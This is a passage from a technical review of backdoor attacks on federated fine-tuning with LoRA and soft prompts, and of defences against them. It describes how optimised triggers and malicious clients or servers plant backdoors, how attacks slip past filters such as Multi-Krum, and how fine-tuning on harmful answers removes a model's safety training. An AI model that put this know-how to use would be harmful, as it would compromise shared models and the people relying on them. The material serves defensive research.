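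Vuillod and colleagues consider the short window misleading because the attack ends while the model is still learning the backdoor. Under full fine-tuning, they tested windows of 40, 70 and 100 rounds, which gave final ASRs of 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%. Although these ASRs are similar, the backdoor lasted more than three times as long after the 100-round window as after the 40-round one. ASR measures only the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, not how firmly it assigns them. A longer attack can keep strengthening the backdoor after the ASR has almost stopped rising.

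The researchers then extended the window to 200 rounds, and the order of the ranks reversed. The next table gives the backdoor's lifespan under the baseline attack, measured as the number of rounds its ASR stayed above 60%. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 330 | 767 | 960 | Over 1,500 |
| GTSRB | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |
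| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |

The backdoor lasted longer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on every dataset, and it lasted longest at rank 2. On CIFAR-10, however, rank made little difference, and the main gap was between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The paper doesn't make clear when its count of rounds starts. Its formula defines lifespan as the last round in which the ASR is above 60%, counted from the start of training. The CIFAR-10 value of 90 can't be counted that way, because the attackers had reached 95% by round 30 and stayed until round 200, so it must be counted from the end of the attack. But "over 1,500" is hard to explain on that basis, since a run of 1,500 rounds has only 1,300 left after the attack. If the EuroSAT figures are counted from the start of training, the true lifespans are 130, 567, 760 and over 1,300 rounds. The order stays the same, and LoRA's relative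 disadvantage is even larger.

The order also held when the researchers changed the number of attackers or the share of poisoned images. With only two malicious clients, though, the lifespans at ranks 32, 8 and 2 were nearly the same, at 577, 587 and 589 rounds, compared with 369 for full fine-tuning. At rank 2, those two attackers needed 186 of their 200 rounds to reach an ASR of 95%, so the backdoor had little time to become established before the attack ended.

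The tables give one value per setting and don't report variation between runs, so small differences between ranks may be noise. With five attackers, for example, the lifespan at rank 2 was over 1,500 rounds when 25% or 100% of their images were poisoned, but 1,166 rounds when 50% were.

### Why a low-rank backdoor may last longer

After the attackers leave, honest training damages the backdoor only by accident, so a model that changes less should keep its backdoor longer. To test this, Vuillod and colleagues measured how much the parameters changed over every 50 rounds:

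$$\sigma_t = \operatorname{std}(\theta_t - \theta_{t-50})$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of parameters at round $t$, and std is the standard deviation across the list. After round 500, $\sigma$ was about 50 times higher under full fine-tuning than at rank 2, and about ten times higher than at rank 32. ASR fell faster where the parameters changed faster.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it is unclear from the formula whether $\theta$ includes the frozen weights. If it does, the frozen weights add many zeros to the list of changes. If each trainable parameter moved equally far in all versions, the zeros alone would make $\sigma$ about 32 times lower at rank 2 than under full fine-tuning, and about nine times lower at rank 32, which is close to the measured factors. A change in $B$ or $A$ also isn't directly comparable to a change in the full weight matrix, since the model uses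 the product of $B$ and $A$.

Other results support the explanation more directly. In plots of the model's internal representations 1,000 rounds after the attack, triggered images still clustered near the target class at rank 2, but had returned to their original classes under full fine-tuning. When clients also trained LoRA on the feed-forward matrices, which gave them six times as many trainable parameters, the backdoor's lifespan became shorter and closer to that of full fine-tuning, though also less stable.

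All versions used the same learning rate, 0.002, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. This could explain some of LoRA's slowness in both learning and losing the backdoor, but probably not all of it. On EuroSAT, rank 32 and full fine-tuning learned the task and the backdoor at almost exactly the same speed, but the backdoor lasted more than twice as long at rank 32. CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern. The backdoor took 28 rounds to insert at rank 32 and lasted 200, while under full fine-tuning it took 30 rounds and lasted 90.

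The length of the attack window also changed which attack looked most dangerous. Under full fine-tuning, A3FL's backdoor lasted longest after a 30-round window, mainly because A3FL inserted it fastest. DBA did much better with a 200-round window. At rank 2 with the same 200-round window, the backdoors from DBA and Neurotoxin faded sooner than the plain red square's, even though Neurotoxin is designed to make backdoors last.

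### Resetting a little of the module at a time

Vuillod and colleagues propose a way to keep a low LoRA rank, which slows the insertion of a backdoor, without making the backdoor last longer. Every five rounds, the system resets a different 1% of the LoRA parameters to their starting values, returning to the same parameters after 500 rounds. The clients then retrain the reset parameters, and once the attackers have gone, only honest clients take part.

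At rank 2, after a 200-round attack, the backdoor faded within a few hundred rounds instead of lasting more than 1,500. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The researchers report a similar effect for the other three attacks.

The reset requires no knowledge of the trigger and no inspection of individual updates, so it should also work with secure aggregation. But it is meant for use after an attack has ended, since an attacker who stays in the federation also takes part in the relearning. Vuillod and colleagues do not claim that it prevents insertion. The reset also erases only what is in $B$ and $A$, so it would leave part of the backdoor in place in systems such as FLoRA, which add each round's updates to the base weights.

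### Slow learning or too little capacity?

The vision model learned its task before its backdoor, which matches an earlier finding about language models. In Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, a single user trains RoBERTa-base on a poisoned dataset. The model first learns the ordinary task, a stage the researchers call moderate fitting, and then learns the trigger. They tried to keep training within the first stage by reducing the number of passes over the data, the learning rate or the model's capacity.

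Ordinary LoRA and adapters did not protect the model well. Zhu and colleagues argue that LoRA restricts each matrix separately, which leaves the model as a whole with plenty of capacity. They therefore generated all the module's parameters from one small network:

$$v = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 e)$$

The vector $v$ lists every parameter of the module, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and the layer between $W_1$ and $W_2$ is very narrow. Training changes $W_1$, $W_2$ and the vector $e$. For adapters trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with a rare word as the backdoor trigger, narrowing this layer from 32 numbers to 4 cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.15% to 8.11%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.51% to 93.68%.

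Capacity may be the wrong explanation, however. Even if the middle layer is a single number, $W_2$ has a separate trainable weight for each entry of $v$, so the network can still produce any $v$ at all. The narrow layer does change how fast $v$ moves. If $m = \sigma(W_1e)$ is the middle layer's output and $g$ is the gradient with respect to $v$, one step of plain gradient descent on $W_2$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes $v$ by

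$$\Delta v = -\eta\,\|m\|^2 g$$

A narrower layer has fewer entries in $m$, which tends to make $\|m\|^2$ smaller and so acts like a lower learning rate. This would fit the researchers' other results, since training more briefly or more slowly also weakened backdoors when every weight was trainable. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, for example, full fine-tuning gave an ASR of 100% and clean accuracy of 94.6% after 15 passes over the data, compared with 35.2% and 90.8% after one pass.

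These defences work only while the task is much easier to learn than the trigger. With a middle layer of width one and a tenth of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 11.6% when the trigger was a rare word and 42.1% when it was a grammatical structure. With a fifth of the data poisoned, the ASR for the grammatical structure rose to 65.9%. A federation that trains for 1,500 rounds will also eventually leave the early stage of training, however slowly it learns.

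### Evidence that LoRA resists new backdoors

The most direct comparison of backdoor insertion outside federated learning found a clear advantage for LoRA over full fine-tuning. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model BERT-large on six classification tasks with partly poisoned data, using either rank-8 LoRA or full fine-tuning. They ran each experiment five times.

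LoRA resisted the backdoor up to 30% better on some tasks, including film-review sentiment, and about equally well on CoLA, the grammar task. Without the trigger, the two methods performed about the same. But LoRA did worse when the attacker gave random training examples the wrong label, which lowers overall accuracy without planting a backdoor. Raising the rank from 4 to 512 made LoRA more vulnerable to the backdoor and less vulnerable to wrong labels.

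Their theory starts from a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, the dot product between the gradients of the model's output for two inputs. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. Consider one weight matrix at the start of LoRA training, when $B$ is still zero. If two inputs reach the matrix as $h$ and $h'$, then, leaving out shared constants,

$$K_{\text{full}} = h^{\top}h', \qquad K_{\text{LoRA}} = h^{\top}A^{\top}A\,h'$$

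The matrix $A^{\top}A$ removes every input component outside the few directions that $A$ keeps, and at the usual starting values it shrinks the remaining components too. LoRA therefore responds less to any given example, including a poisoned one. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for the model to learn a trigger separately from the main task. Wrong labels, by contrast, do the most damage when their effect overlaps with that of clean examples.

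The mathematics supports the claim about slower learning better than the claim about backdoors. Because $A$ starts out random, $K_{\text{LoRA}}$ is on average $K_{\text{full}}$ times a constant, for both clean and poisoned examples. For rank 8 and a width of 1,024, the constant is about 0.0026. A higher learning rate can compensate for it, so the theory doesn't establish that LoRA slows the learning of a backdoor more than the learning of the task.

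The experiments are stronger evidence because they allow for the different learning rates that LoRA and full fine-tuning need. Liang and colleagues tuned the learning rates and used 0.00003 for low-rank LoRA and 0.000003 for full fine-tuning, which is close to the tenfold gap LoRA usually needs. They also used the lower rate for high-rank LoRA, so the learning rate could explain part of the difference between ranks. However, high-rank LoRA was more vulnerable, even though a lower learning rate would normally slow the learning of a backdoor.

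A smaller study supports the effect of rank, though it did not test full fine-tuning. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it. With 25 poisoned examples among about 570, the ASR averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy was between 95.4% and 96.6% at all three ranks. The main runs lasted only 200 training steps, so the rank-8 module may have needed more training to learn the backdoor.

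Lelle also found that the backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward matrices in the middle and later layers. Interfering with one of these matrices cut the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%, while interfering with the value matrices had little effect. Applying LoRA only to query and value matrices might therefore make a federation harder to attack, but it would not guarantee protection, because Vuillod and colleagues inserted their image backdoors through those same matrices.

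None of these centralised experiments measured how long a backdoor lasts once the poisoned data stop. Their finding that LoRA resists insertion is therefore compatible with the longer backdoor lifespans in the federated experiment.

### Poison spread across honest clients

A backdoor can also enter through honest clients that have unknowingly collected poisoned data, for example from a public website. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, using ten clients, 100 rounds and rank-4 LoRA. The base models were Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, and the task was answering factual questions.

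A rank of 4 did not prevent a nearly perfect backdoor in a model with seven billion weights. With a tenth of the data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 92.8% to 99.5%. Results were similar whether the trigger was the ordinary word "Firstly" or a set of rare strings. Even 2% of poisoned data, spread evenly over the clients, gave an ASR above 70%.

Averaging does not dilute a backdoor when many clients push the module in the same direction. If one client out of ten sends an update with a backdoor component of size 1 and the others send none, the average contains a component of 0.1. If all ten clients send a component of 0.1, the average is the same, but no single update stands out.

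Zhao, Hu and Liu measure this with a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. They estimate the backdoor's direction $v$ from the difference between the average update of the affected clients and that of the clean ones, then split the server's combined update $\Delta$ into a part along $v$ and the rest:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\|\Delta_{v}\|^2}{\|\Delta - \Delta_{v}\|^2}$$

The ratio rose early in training, then fell as the model finished learning the backdoor. It peaked highest when about half the clients were affected. The researchers attribute the lower peaks beyond one half to how the ratio is measured, since the few remaining clean clients give a poor estimate of a normal update. The ratio is useful for research but not for detection, because a server would need to know already which clients had poisoned data.

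Krum and FreqFed, a filter that looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, kept the ASR near zero as long as clients carrying the backdoor were a minority. Once they were the majority, every defence tested failed, because such rules treat the majority as normal.

The researchers also state that models often learn a backdoor faster than the main task, whereas Zhu and colleagues and Vuillod and colleagues found the opposite. Which one a model learns faster probably depends on the task. A fixed malicious reply may be easier to learn than the answers to trivia questions, but a pre-trained model can learn to classify sentiment or land use very quickly. If so, stopping training early is a less promising defence for chat models than for classifiers.

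### Rank and a dishonest server

*When the Aggregator Cheats*, a study that includes full fine-tuning, treats the server as the attacker. The server estimates the clients' training text from their updates and uses the estimated text to plant a backdoor in the finished model. The trigger is a question, such as a request for a clinic, and the target is an answer that includes an advertisement. The table gives the ASR in percent for the same version of the attack.

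| Model and dataset | Full fine-tuning | Rank 1,024 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, medical | 95 | 93 | 75 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, mental health | 100 | 93 | 72 |
| Qwen3 8B, medical | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B, mental health | 75 | 92 | 95 |

The LLaMA results suggest that a lower rank makes the backdoor harder to insert. With Qwen3, the effect was smaller on the medical data, and the order was reversed on the mental health data, where full fine-tuning had the lowest attack success rate.

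The rank-512 LLaMA model had also learned its ordinary medical task less well. Before the attack, its answers scored 5.93 out of 10, compared with 7.46 at rank 1,024 and 7.69 under full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of trainable parameters and the difficulty of training at this rank. They found ranks of 256 or less hard to train at all under FedAvg, but Zhao, Hu and Liu trained models of similar size at rank 4, so the difficulty may come more from the training setup than from low rank itself. Most federated systems use ranks far below 512, so these figures are a poor guide to what would happen at rank 8.

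### Which comparisons are fair

Of these six studies, three directly compare LoRA with full fine-tuning under the same attack. They differ in what they hold equal.

| Study | Setting | Comparison with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vuillod and colleagues | Malicious clients | Same data, attack and learning rate |
| Liang and colleagues | One user, poisoned data | Same data and attack, learning rates tuned separately |
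| *When the Aggregator Cheats* | Dishonest server | Same attack, but ordinary performance differed |
| Zhu and colleagues | One user, poisoned data | Both methods tested, with different learning rates |
| Lelle | One user, poisoned data | None |
| Zhao, Hu and Liu | Honest clients, poisoned data | None |

Liang and colleagues offer the fairest comparison of backdoor insertion, because each method had a suitable learning rate and reached similar clean performance. Their results favour LoRA. Only Vuillod and colleagues compare persistence, and their results favour full fine-tuning. Using identical settings makes their experiment easy to interpret but may put LoRA at a disadvantage. They also capped every update at the same size, although a given cap restricts a pair of low-rank factors differently from a full set of weights.

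The result on persistence also comes only from image classifiers with a visible patch as the trigger. Vuillod and colleagues propose studying language models next, since a text trigger can be a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure or a style, and the backdoor might fade at a different rate for each. *FedGraph*, an October 2026 paper on a defence for federated language models, still describes the impact of backdoors under federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

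## Backdoors carried by shared soft prompts

Malicious clients can plant a backdoor through a shared soft prompt, even though the prompt changes none of the model's weights. In experiments on image classifiers, this kind of attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% on several datasets. In an earlier test on language models, a simpler attack had almost no effect. The difference is probably due mainly to the trigger, which the successful attackers adjusted to suit the frozen model.

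### How a prompt and a trigger combine

Most of these experiments use CLIP, which matches images with captions using two frozen networks. The image encoder turns a picture $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. The text encoder turns the soft prompt, followed by the name of a class $c$, into a vector $g_c$. All vectors have length one, and the model chooses the class whose $g_c$ has the largest dot product with $f(x)$. In the usual setup, clients train only a prompt for the text encoder, so they can change the class vectors but not the image vectors.

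Suppose that a picture belongs to class $y$ and the attacker's target is class $t$. The model prefers the target if the dot product of the image vector with $g_t - g_y$ is positive. Let $w$ be the value of $g_t - g_y$ under an honest prompt, $s$ the change that malicious training makes to it, and $d$ the change that the trigger makes to the image vector. For a triggered picture, the dot product is

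$$(f(x)+d)\cdot(w+s) = f(x)\cdot w + d\cdot w + f(x)\cdot s + d\cdot s$$

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Term | What it measures | Malicious client's own prompt | Average of ten prompts | Average, better trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)\cdot w$ | Clean picture, honest prompt | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| $d\cdot w$ | Trigger's effect under an honest prompt | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
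| $f(x)\cdot s$ | Malicious training's effect on the clean picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $d\cdot s$ | Extra effect when both are present | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Total | Positive if the target wins | 0.02 | −0.052 | 0.008 |

The backdoor works on the malicious client's own device, but averaging that client's prompt with nine honest ones cuts $s$ to roughly a tenth, and the backdoor stops working. The trigger never passes through the server, so averaging does not weaken it, and an attacker can make up for the diluted prompt with a better trigger. Freezing the image encoder also helps the attacker, because the trigger then changes a picture's vector in the same way in every round and on every client. Clean accuracy stays high as long as $f(x)\cdot s$ is close to zero for ordinary pictures.

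### An optimised trigger on eight image datasets

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BadPromptFL*, tested an attack of this kind. The malicious clients have two objectives, which they combine in one loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The clean loss is low when ordinary pictures get the right label. The backdoor loss is low when triggered pictures match the text vector of the target class, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. The trigger is faint noise over the whole picture that changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255.

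All clients took part in all 100 rounds, and each client had six labelled examples per class. The table gives the results in percent for IID data and CLIP with a vision transformer (ViT).

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 82.27 | 82.26 | 97.49 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.94 | 95.94 | 92.17 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 85.62 | 85.54 | 90.35 |
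| FGVC Aircraft | 42.78 | 43.29 | 85.54 |
| Oxford Flowers | 97.85 | 97.12 | 83.48 |
| Stanford Cars | 82.15 | 82.27 | 83.36 |
| DTD (textures) | 74.17 | 73.05 | 67.38 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.68 | 92.97 | 63.26 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. The attack success rate (ASR) here averaged 83% across the eight datasets and exceeded 90% on only three, although the paper's summary mentions rates above 90%. The image encoder also affected the ASR, which was 83.0% on textures with a ResNet-50 instead of the transformer.

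The paper doesn't state what share of the clients was malicious in these runs. A separate test on four datasets with non-IID data varied the share from 10% to 40%. The ASR rose with the share and in most cases came close to 100% once more than a fifth of the clients were malicious. The paper's non-IID figures need some caution because the text and the results table disagree in one case. For flowers with the ResNet-50 encoder, the text reports that the attack lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 61.1%, while the table shows a rise from 64.53% to 91.84%.

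### Filters and noise

Zhang and colleagues also tested four defences, apparently on non-IID data. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to the majority. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar to one another, and Multi Metric checks for updates of unusual size or direction. The fourth adds noise for differential privacy. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for the transformer version of CLIP.

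| Defence | Caltech101 | Flowers | EuroSAT | UCF101 | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2, 92.0 | 94.8, 95.5 | 75.2, 99.5 | 77.6, 95.4 | 65.4, 71.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 95.1, 92.0 | 93.7, 94.1 | 77.4, 93.3 | 78.1, 97.1 | 64.8, 83.4 |
| FoolsGold | 90.6, 69.0 | 57.3, 4.4 | 42.1, 35.1 | 52.5, 6.7 | 43.8, 57.9 |
| Multi Metric | 93.8, 5.2 | 92.5, 87.8 | 76.8, 6.2 | 77.3, 42.6 | 66.4, 2.1 |
| Added noise | 91.6, 44.3 | 65.1, 70.7 | 39.7, 89.4 | 66.1, 78.3 | 39.8, 38.7 |
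| CLIP without training | 92.9, – | 71.3, – | 47.5, – | 66.8, – | 43.1, – |

Multi-Krum barely reduced the attack success rate, and on textures the rate was higher with Multi-Krum than without it. FoolsGold and added noise did more against the backdoor, but they also reduced accuracy on the ordinary task so much that it fell below CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, on all five datasets with added noise and on four of them with FoolsGold.

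Multi Metric looks much better but was unreliable. It kept accuracy high and cut the ASR to between 2% and 6% on three datasets, but left it at 87.8% on flowers. With the ResNet-50 encoder, the ASR stayed above 95% on every dataset except textures.

Methods that examine the finished model or its inputs did no better. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour, flagged none of the four backdoored models tested, even with 500 local images. Pruning suspicious neurons lowered the ASR only when it also destroyed clean accuracy.

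### A fixed trigger word on language models

The backdoor test in *FedPrompt* had the opposite result. Zhao and colleagues used the same three language models, ten clients and 20 prompt vectors as in their accuracy tests, but made one client malicious. That client poisoned all its training data with a fixed trigger word, then trained normally. The eight text datasets covered sentiment, toxic language, spam and relations between sentences.

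The researchers measured the ASR with and without the attack, so that ordinary errors aren't counted as effects of the attack. On film reviews (SST-2) with BERT and IID data, the ASR was 12.4% without the attack and 13.3% with it. Across all 48 combinations of dataset, model and data distribution, the attack raised the ASR by at most 5.8 percentage points. In 15 of them, the ASR was lower with the attack.

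The 20 vectors had enough capacity for the backdoor, since the ASR on the malicious client's own device reached 100% after one round of local training. The ASR collapsed when the server averaged the prompts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that federated prompt tuning is robust to ordinary backdoor attacks, though they note that special methods might still succeed.

### Which difference matters most

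*BadPromptFL* and *FedPrompt* differ in the trigger, the type of model and possibly the share of malicious clients, so comparing them directly cannot separate the effects of these differences. *ShadowFPT* compares fixed and optimised triggers in the same federation. One of its 20 CLIP clients is malicious, and each client holds pictures from five classes that no other client has. With plain averaging on Caltech101, a fixed patch gave an ASR of 2.1%, and a fixed pattern blended over the picture gave 24.5%. A3FL, which adapts its trigger during training, reached 64.6%. The paper's own attack, which optimises its trigger against the frozen image encoder before the first round, reached 92.4%.

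A small share of malicious clients therefore doesn't guarantee safety, since 5% was enough here. The attack in *FedPrompt* failed with a share of 10%. The share still matters for weaker attacks.

The type of model may matter too. An attacker can adjust the noise in an image by tiny amounts, but a text trigger has to consist of actual words. In a language model, the prompt and the trigger also pass through the same network, so changing the prompt can alter how the model processes the trigger. None of these studies tested an optimised trigger on a language model.

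The choice of which parameters to freeze probably explains little, because both studies froze the whole pre-trained model and trained only the prompt. In *ShadowFPT*, the attack worked about equally well whether clients trained prompts for CLIP's text encoder, its image encoder or both, with average ASRs between 96% and 99%.

Part of the high ASR may come from adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model nobody has poisoned, rather than from a backdoor. The trigger can create such inputs if $d\cdot w$ in the formula is large enough. *ShadowFPT* measured this effect by using its optimised trigger without poisoning the prompt. On Caltech101, the average ASR over nine aggregation rules was 49.8%, compared with 90.4% for the full attack, so more than half of the success required no malicious training. Zhang and colleagues did not test their trigger on an unpoisoned prompt, so the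 size of this effect in their results is unknown.

### A filter designed for prompts

Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, present both an attack and a defence for federated prompt learning with CLIP. A quarter of the clients are malicious and optimise faint noise triggers, while all clients train four prompt vectors. The defence uses the same property that makes the attack possible. Noise that is invisible to a person still moves a picture's vector in a consistent direction, and a detector can learn to recognise that movement. It works as follows:

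1. Before training starts, the server makes clean and triggered versions of pictures from a public dataset, Caltech101, and trains a small network to tell their vectors apart.
2. In each round, every client sends the server its prompt and the CLIP vectors of its training pictures.
3. The server calculates what share of each client's vectors the detector flags as triggered.
4. The server leaves out the $m$ clients with the highest shares, where $m$ is the number of attackers it assumes, and averages the other prompts.

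The detector needs no labels, and it was more than 90% accurate on datasets it was not trained on. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), which Khan and colleagues call backdoor accuracy, as a percentage. Trimmed mean and median reduce the influence of extreme values in each coordinate, norm bounding caps the size of each update, and FLAME combines clustering, capping and noise.

| Defence | Flowers | Pets | DTD | Aircraft | Food101 |
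|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 16.3 | 34.8 | 93.9 | 20.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3 | 5.6 | 31.0 | 83.1 | 6.4 |
| Median | 10.4 | 5.3 | 28.1 | 79.4 | 5.5 |
| Norm bounding | 22.0 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 86.2 | 17.2 |
| FLAME | 3.8 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| SABRE-FL | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 1.9 |

SABRE-FL had the lowest ASR on every dataset, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its value without a defence. FLAME came fairly close, although it was not designed for prompts. The low ASRs also indicate that these triggers rarely work without a poisoned prompt, unlike the trigger in *ShadowFPT*.

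The attack was weaker than the one in *BadPromptFL*. Its ASR without a defence was 41.7% on flowers and 16.3% on pets, compared with 83.5% and 63.3% in *BadPromptFL*. The noise limit was apparently half as high, and each malicious client used its own trigger. Doubling the noise raised the ASR on textures from 34.8% to 51.4%, which again suggests that the trigger matters a great deal, but it did not help the attacker on pets.

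SABRE-FL did less well in harder settings. With 32 clients, it cut the ASR on aircraft from 89.9% to 24.7%. When the clients' data differed strongly (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.3$), it barely lowered the ASR on aircraft, from 86.7% to 83.9%. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the ASR was higher with the defence (89.6%) than without it (81.3%). The detector may classify the picture vectors of a client that holds only a few kinds of aircraft as unusual, in which case the server would exclude honest clients and keep malicious ones.

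The server also has to guess the number of attackers. When Khan and colleagues deliberately left one attacker in the federation, the ASR on textures was 11.3%, and 25.5% with four. Guessing too high did less harm, since excluding one or two honest clients along with the attackers barely changed clean accuracy.

A more basic weakness is that the server relies on the clients to report their vectors honestly. A malicious client could train on triggered pictures but send only the vectors of clean ones, and the detector would not flag them. The experiments do not test this attack. Sending the vectors also reveals something about each client's private pictures. Khan and colleagues argue that vectors from a frozen encoder leak less than gradients do, but they acknowledge the risk.

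The alternative is to inspect only the prompts. Zhao and colleagues proposed checking the mean and standard deviation of each client's prompt and rejecting outliers, but did not test this. It would probably miss the attack in *ShadowFPT*, where a two-dimensional plot of the clients' prompts shows the malicious one almost at the centre of the honest ones. FLAME, which did well against the noise triggers in *SABRE-FL*, left this attack with an average ASR of 97.9%. *ShadowFPT* discusses SABRE-FL but does not test it, so it is unclear whether a detector trained on faint noise would recognise a visible patch.

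### Prompt tuning and full fine-tuning

None of these four studies runs the same attack on both prompt tuning and full fine-tuning. *FedPrompt* includes full fine-tuning, but only to compare accuracy and traffic. The high ASRs therefore show that federated prompt tuning is vulnerable, but not that it is more vulnerable than full fine-tuning.

Either result is plausible. A frozen image encoder gives the attacker a fixed network to optimise a trigger against, while full fine-tuning changes the encoder in every round and could make an old trigger less effective. But full fine-tuning also gives a malicious client far more parameters in which to store a backdoor. A fair test would optimise a trigger separately for each method and also measure how often that trigger fools an honestly trained model. It would need to continue after the attackers leave, because that is when LoRA did worse than full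 fine-tuning in Vuillod and colleagues' experiment.

Limited evidence weakly suggests that prompt tuning resists simple backdoor attacks better than training every weight. In Li and colleagues' study of compromised foundation models, one malicious client in ten raised the ASR on film reviews to 100% when clients trained every weight of DistilBERT. *FedPrompt* reported an ASR of 13.3% on the same dataset with BERT, also with one malicious client in ten. But the two studies used different models and attack settings, and Li and colleagues trained for 50 rounds rather than *FedPrompt*'s 20, so the gap may not come from the prompts.

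## Defences that inspect updates, adapters or client data

Most defences against malicious clients try to detect harmful updates and exclude them from the average. This can work for small modules when honest clients hold similar data, but it often fails when their data differ. Newer defences look for other signs of an attack, such as clients whose updates are too similar or training examples with unusual gradients.

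### Robust aggregation when honest clients differ

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) tested four robust aggregation rules on federated LoRA in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. Their malicious clients train on harmful questions with compliant answers to remove the safety training that makes the shared model refuse such requests. The attack has no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor, and the attack success rate (ASR) counts harmful answers, as judged by an OpenAI model.

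The base model was Phi-3.5-Mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. All 15 clients took part in each of 20 rounds, and three of them were malicious. The 12 honest clients all held medical exam questions, all held mathematics problems, or were split six and six between the two.

The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, and the geometric median finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops the clients that stand out along it. ClippedClustering caps the size of each update, groups the updates by direction and keeps the larger group. The table gives the ASR in percent on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Before training, the ASR was 1.3%.

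| Rule | Medical data | Mathematical data | Six clients with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The two medians barely helped in any setting, probably because they limit extreme values and these attackers, who trained normally on bad data, didn't produce them. DnC stopped the attack almost completely with medical data, but with mathematical data the attack was more effective under DnC than under plain averaging. DnC had probably removed honest clients, which gave the attackers a larger share of the average.

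Every rule failed on the mixed data, where the lowest ASR on a second set of harmful requests was 72.4%. Grouping removes the attack if the main split separates the 12 honest clients from the three attackers, because it keeps the larger group. It may fail here because the main split falls between the two subjects instead. If the attackers' updates are closer to the medical ones, the larger group contains six medical clients and three attackers, and the attackers' share of the average rises from 20% to 33%.

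The accuracy figures fit this explanation. With DnC on the mixed data, mathematical accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.2%, while medical accuracy fell from 56.9% to 52.0%, as if the rule had mostly discarded medical clients. With ClippedClustering, medical accuracy rose by about four points and mathematical accuracy by only one.

### Smaller modules and lost refusals

Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of module under plain averaging, on four chat models. LoRA was the most vulnerable. By round 20, its ASR was above 70% in most runs with malicious clients, while ASR was typically 40 to 60% for (IA)³ and for LayerNorm tuning, which trains only the scaling numbers in the model's normalisation layers. On Llama 2 7B, LoRA had 40 million trainable parameters, compared with 0.6 million for (IA)³ and 0.3 million for LayerNorm tuning.

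Having fewer trainable parameters therefore did not make the model more vulnerable here. But the smaller modules may have learned less of everything. LoRA was the only method that consistently improved medical accuracy, and the paper reports a single learning rate, which may not have suited all three methods. Even so, training only 0.004% of a model's parameters was enough to undo much of its safety training.

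The experiments have no full fine-tuning baseline, so they cannot show that PEFT itself is to blame, although the paper's title may suggest it.

Retraining the model to refuse harmful requests worked better than any aggregation rule. Three malicious clients took part in roughly the first five of 14 rounds, and the attack success rate rose as high as 57% on one set of requests and 65% on the other. It hardly changed during the next rounds of honest medical training. In the last few rounds, only three clients with safety examples trained the module, and the rate fell below 10%.

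Li and colleagues conclude that this realignment greatly reduces accuracy on the clients' task, but their figures show a smaller loss. For Llama 3.2 3B, medical accuracy fell by up to 3%. Accuracy fell by 20% in mathematics, which these clients were not training for.

Realignment is less promising against a backdoor with a trigger. The safety examples contain harmful requests, so training on them penalises harmful answers, but they would not contain an unknown trigger. The model could therefore learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests while still responding to the trigger.

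### Clients that agree too closely

Malicious clients who share a trigger and a target have a common goal that honest clients lack. Two recent defences therefore look for groups of clients whose updates are unusually similar, whereas defences usually look for clients whose updates differ from the rest.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, have the server draw a network of clients in every round:

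1. The server compares the directions of each pair of updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
2. It links two clients if their similarity is above 0.8.
3. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links the client has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how near it is to all the others on average.
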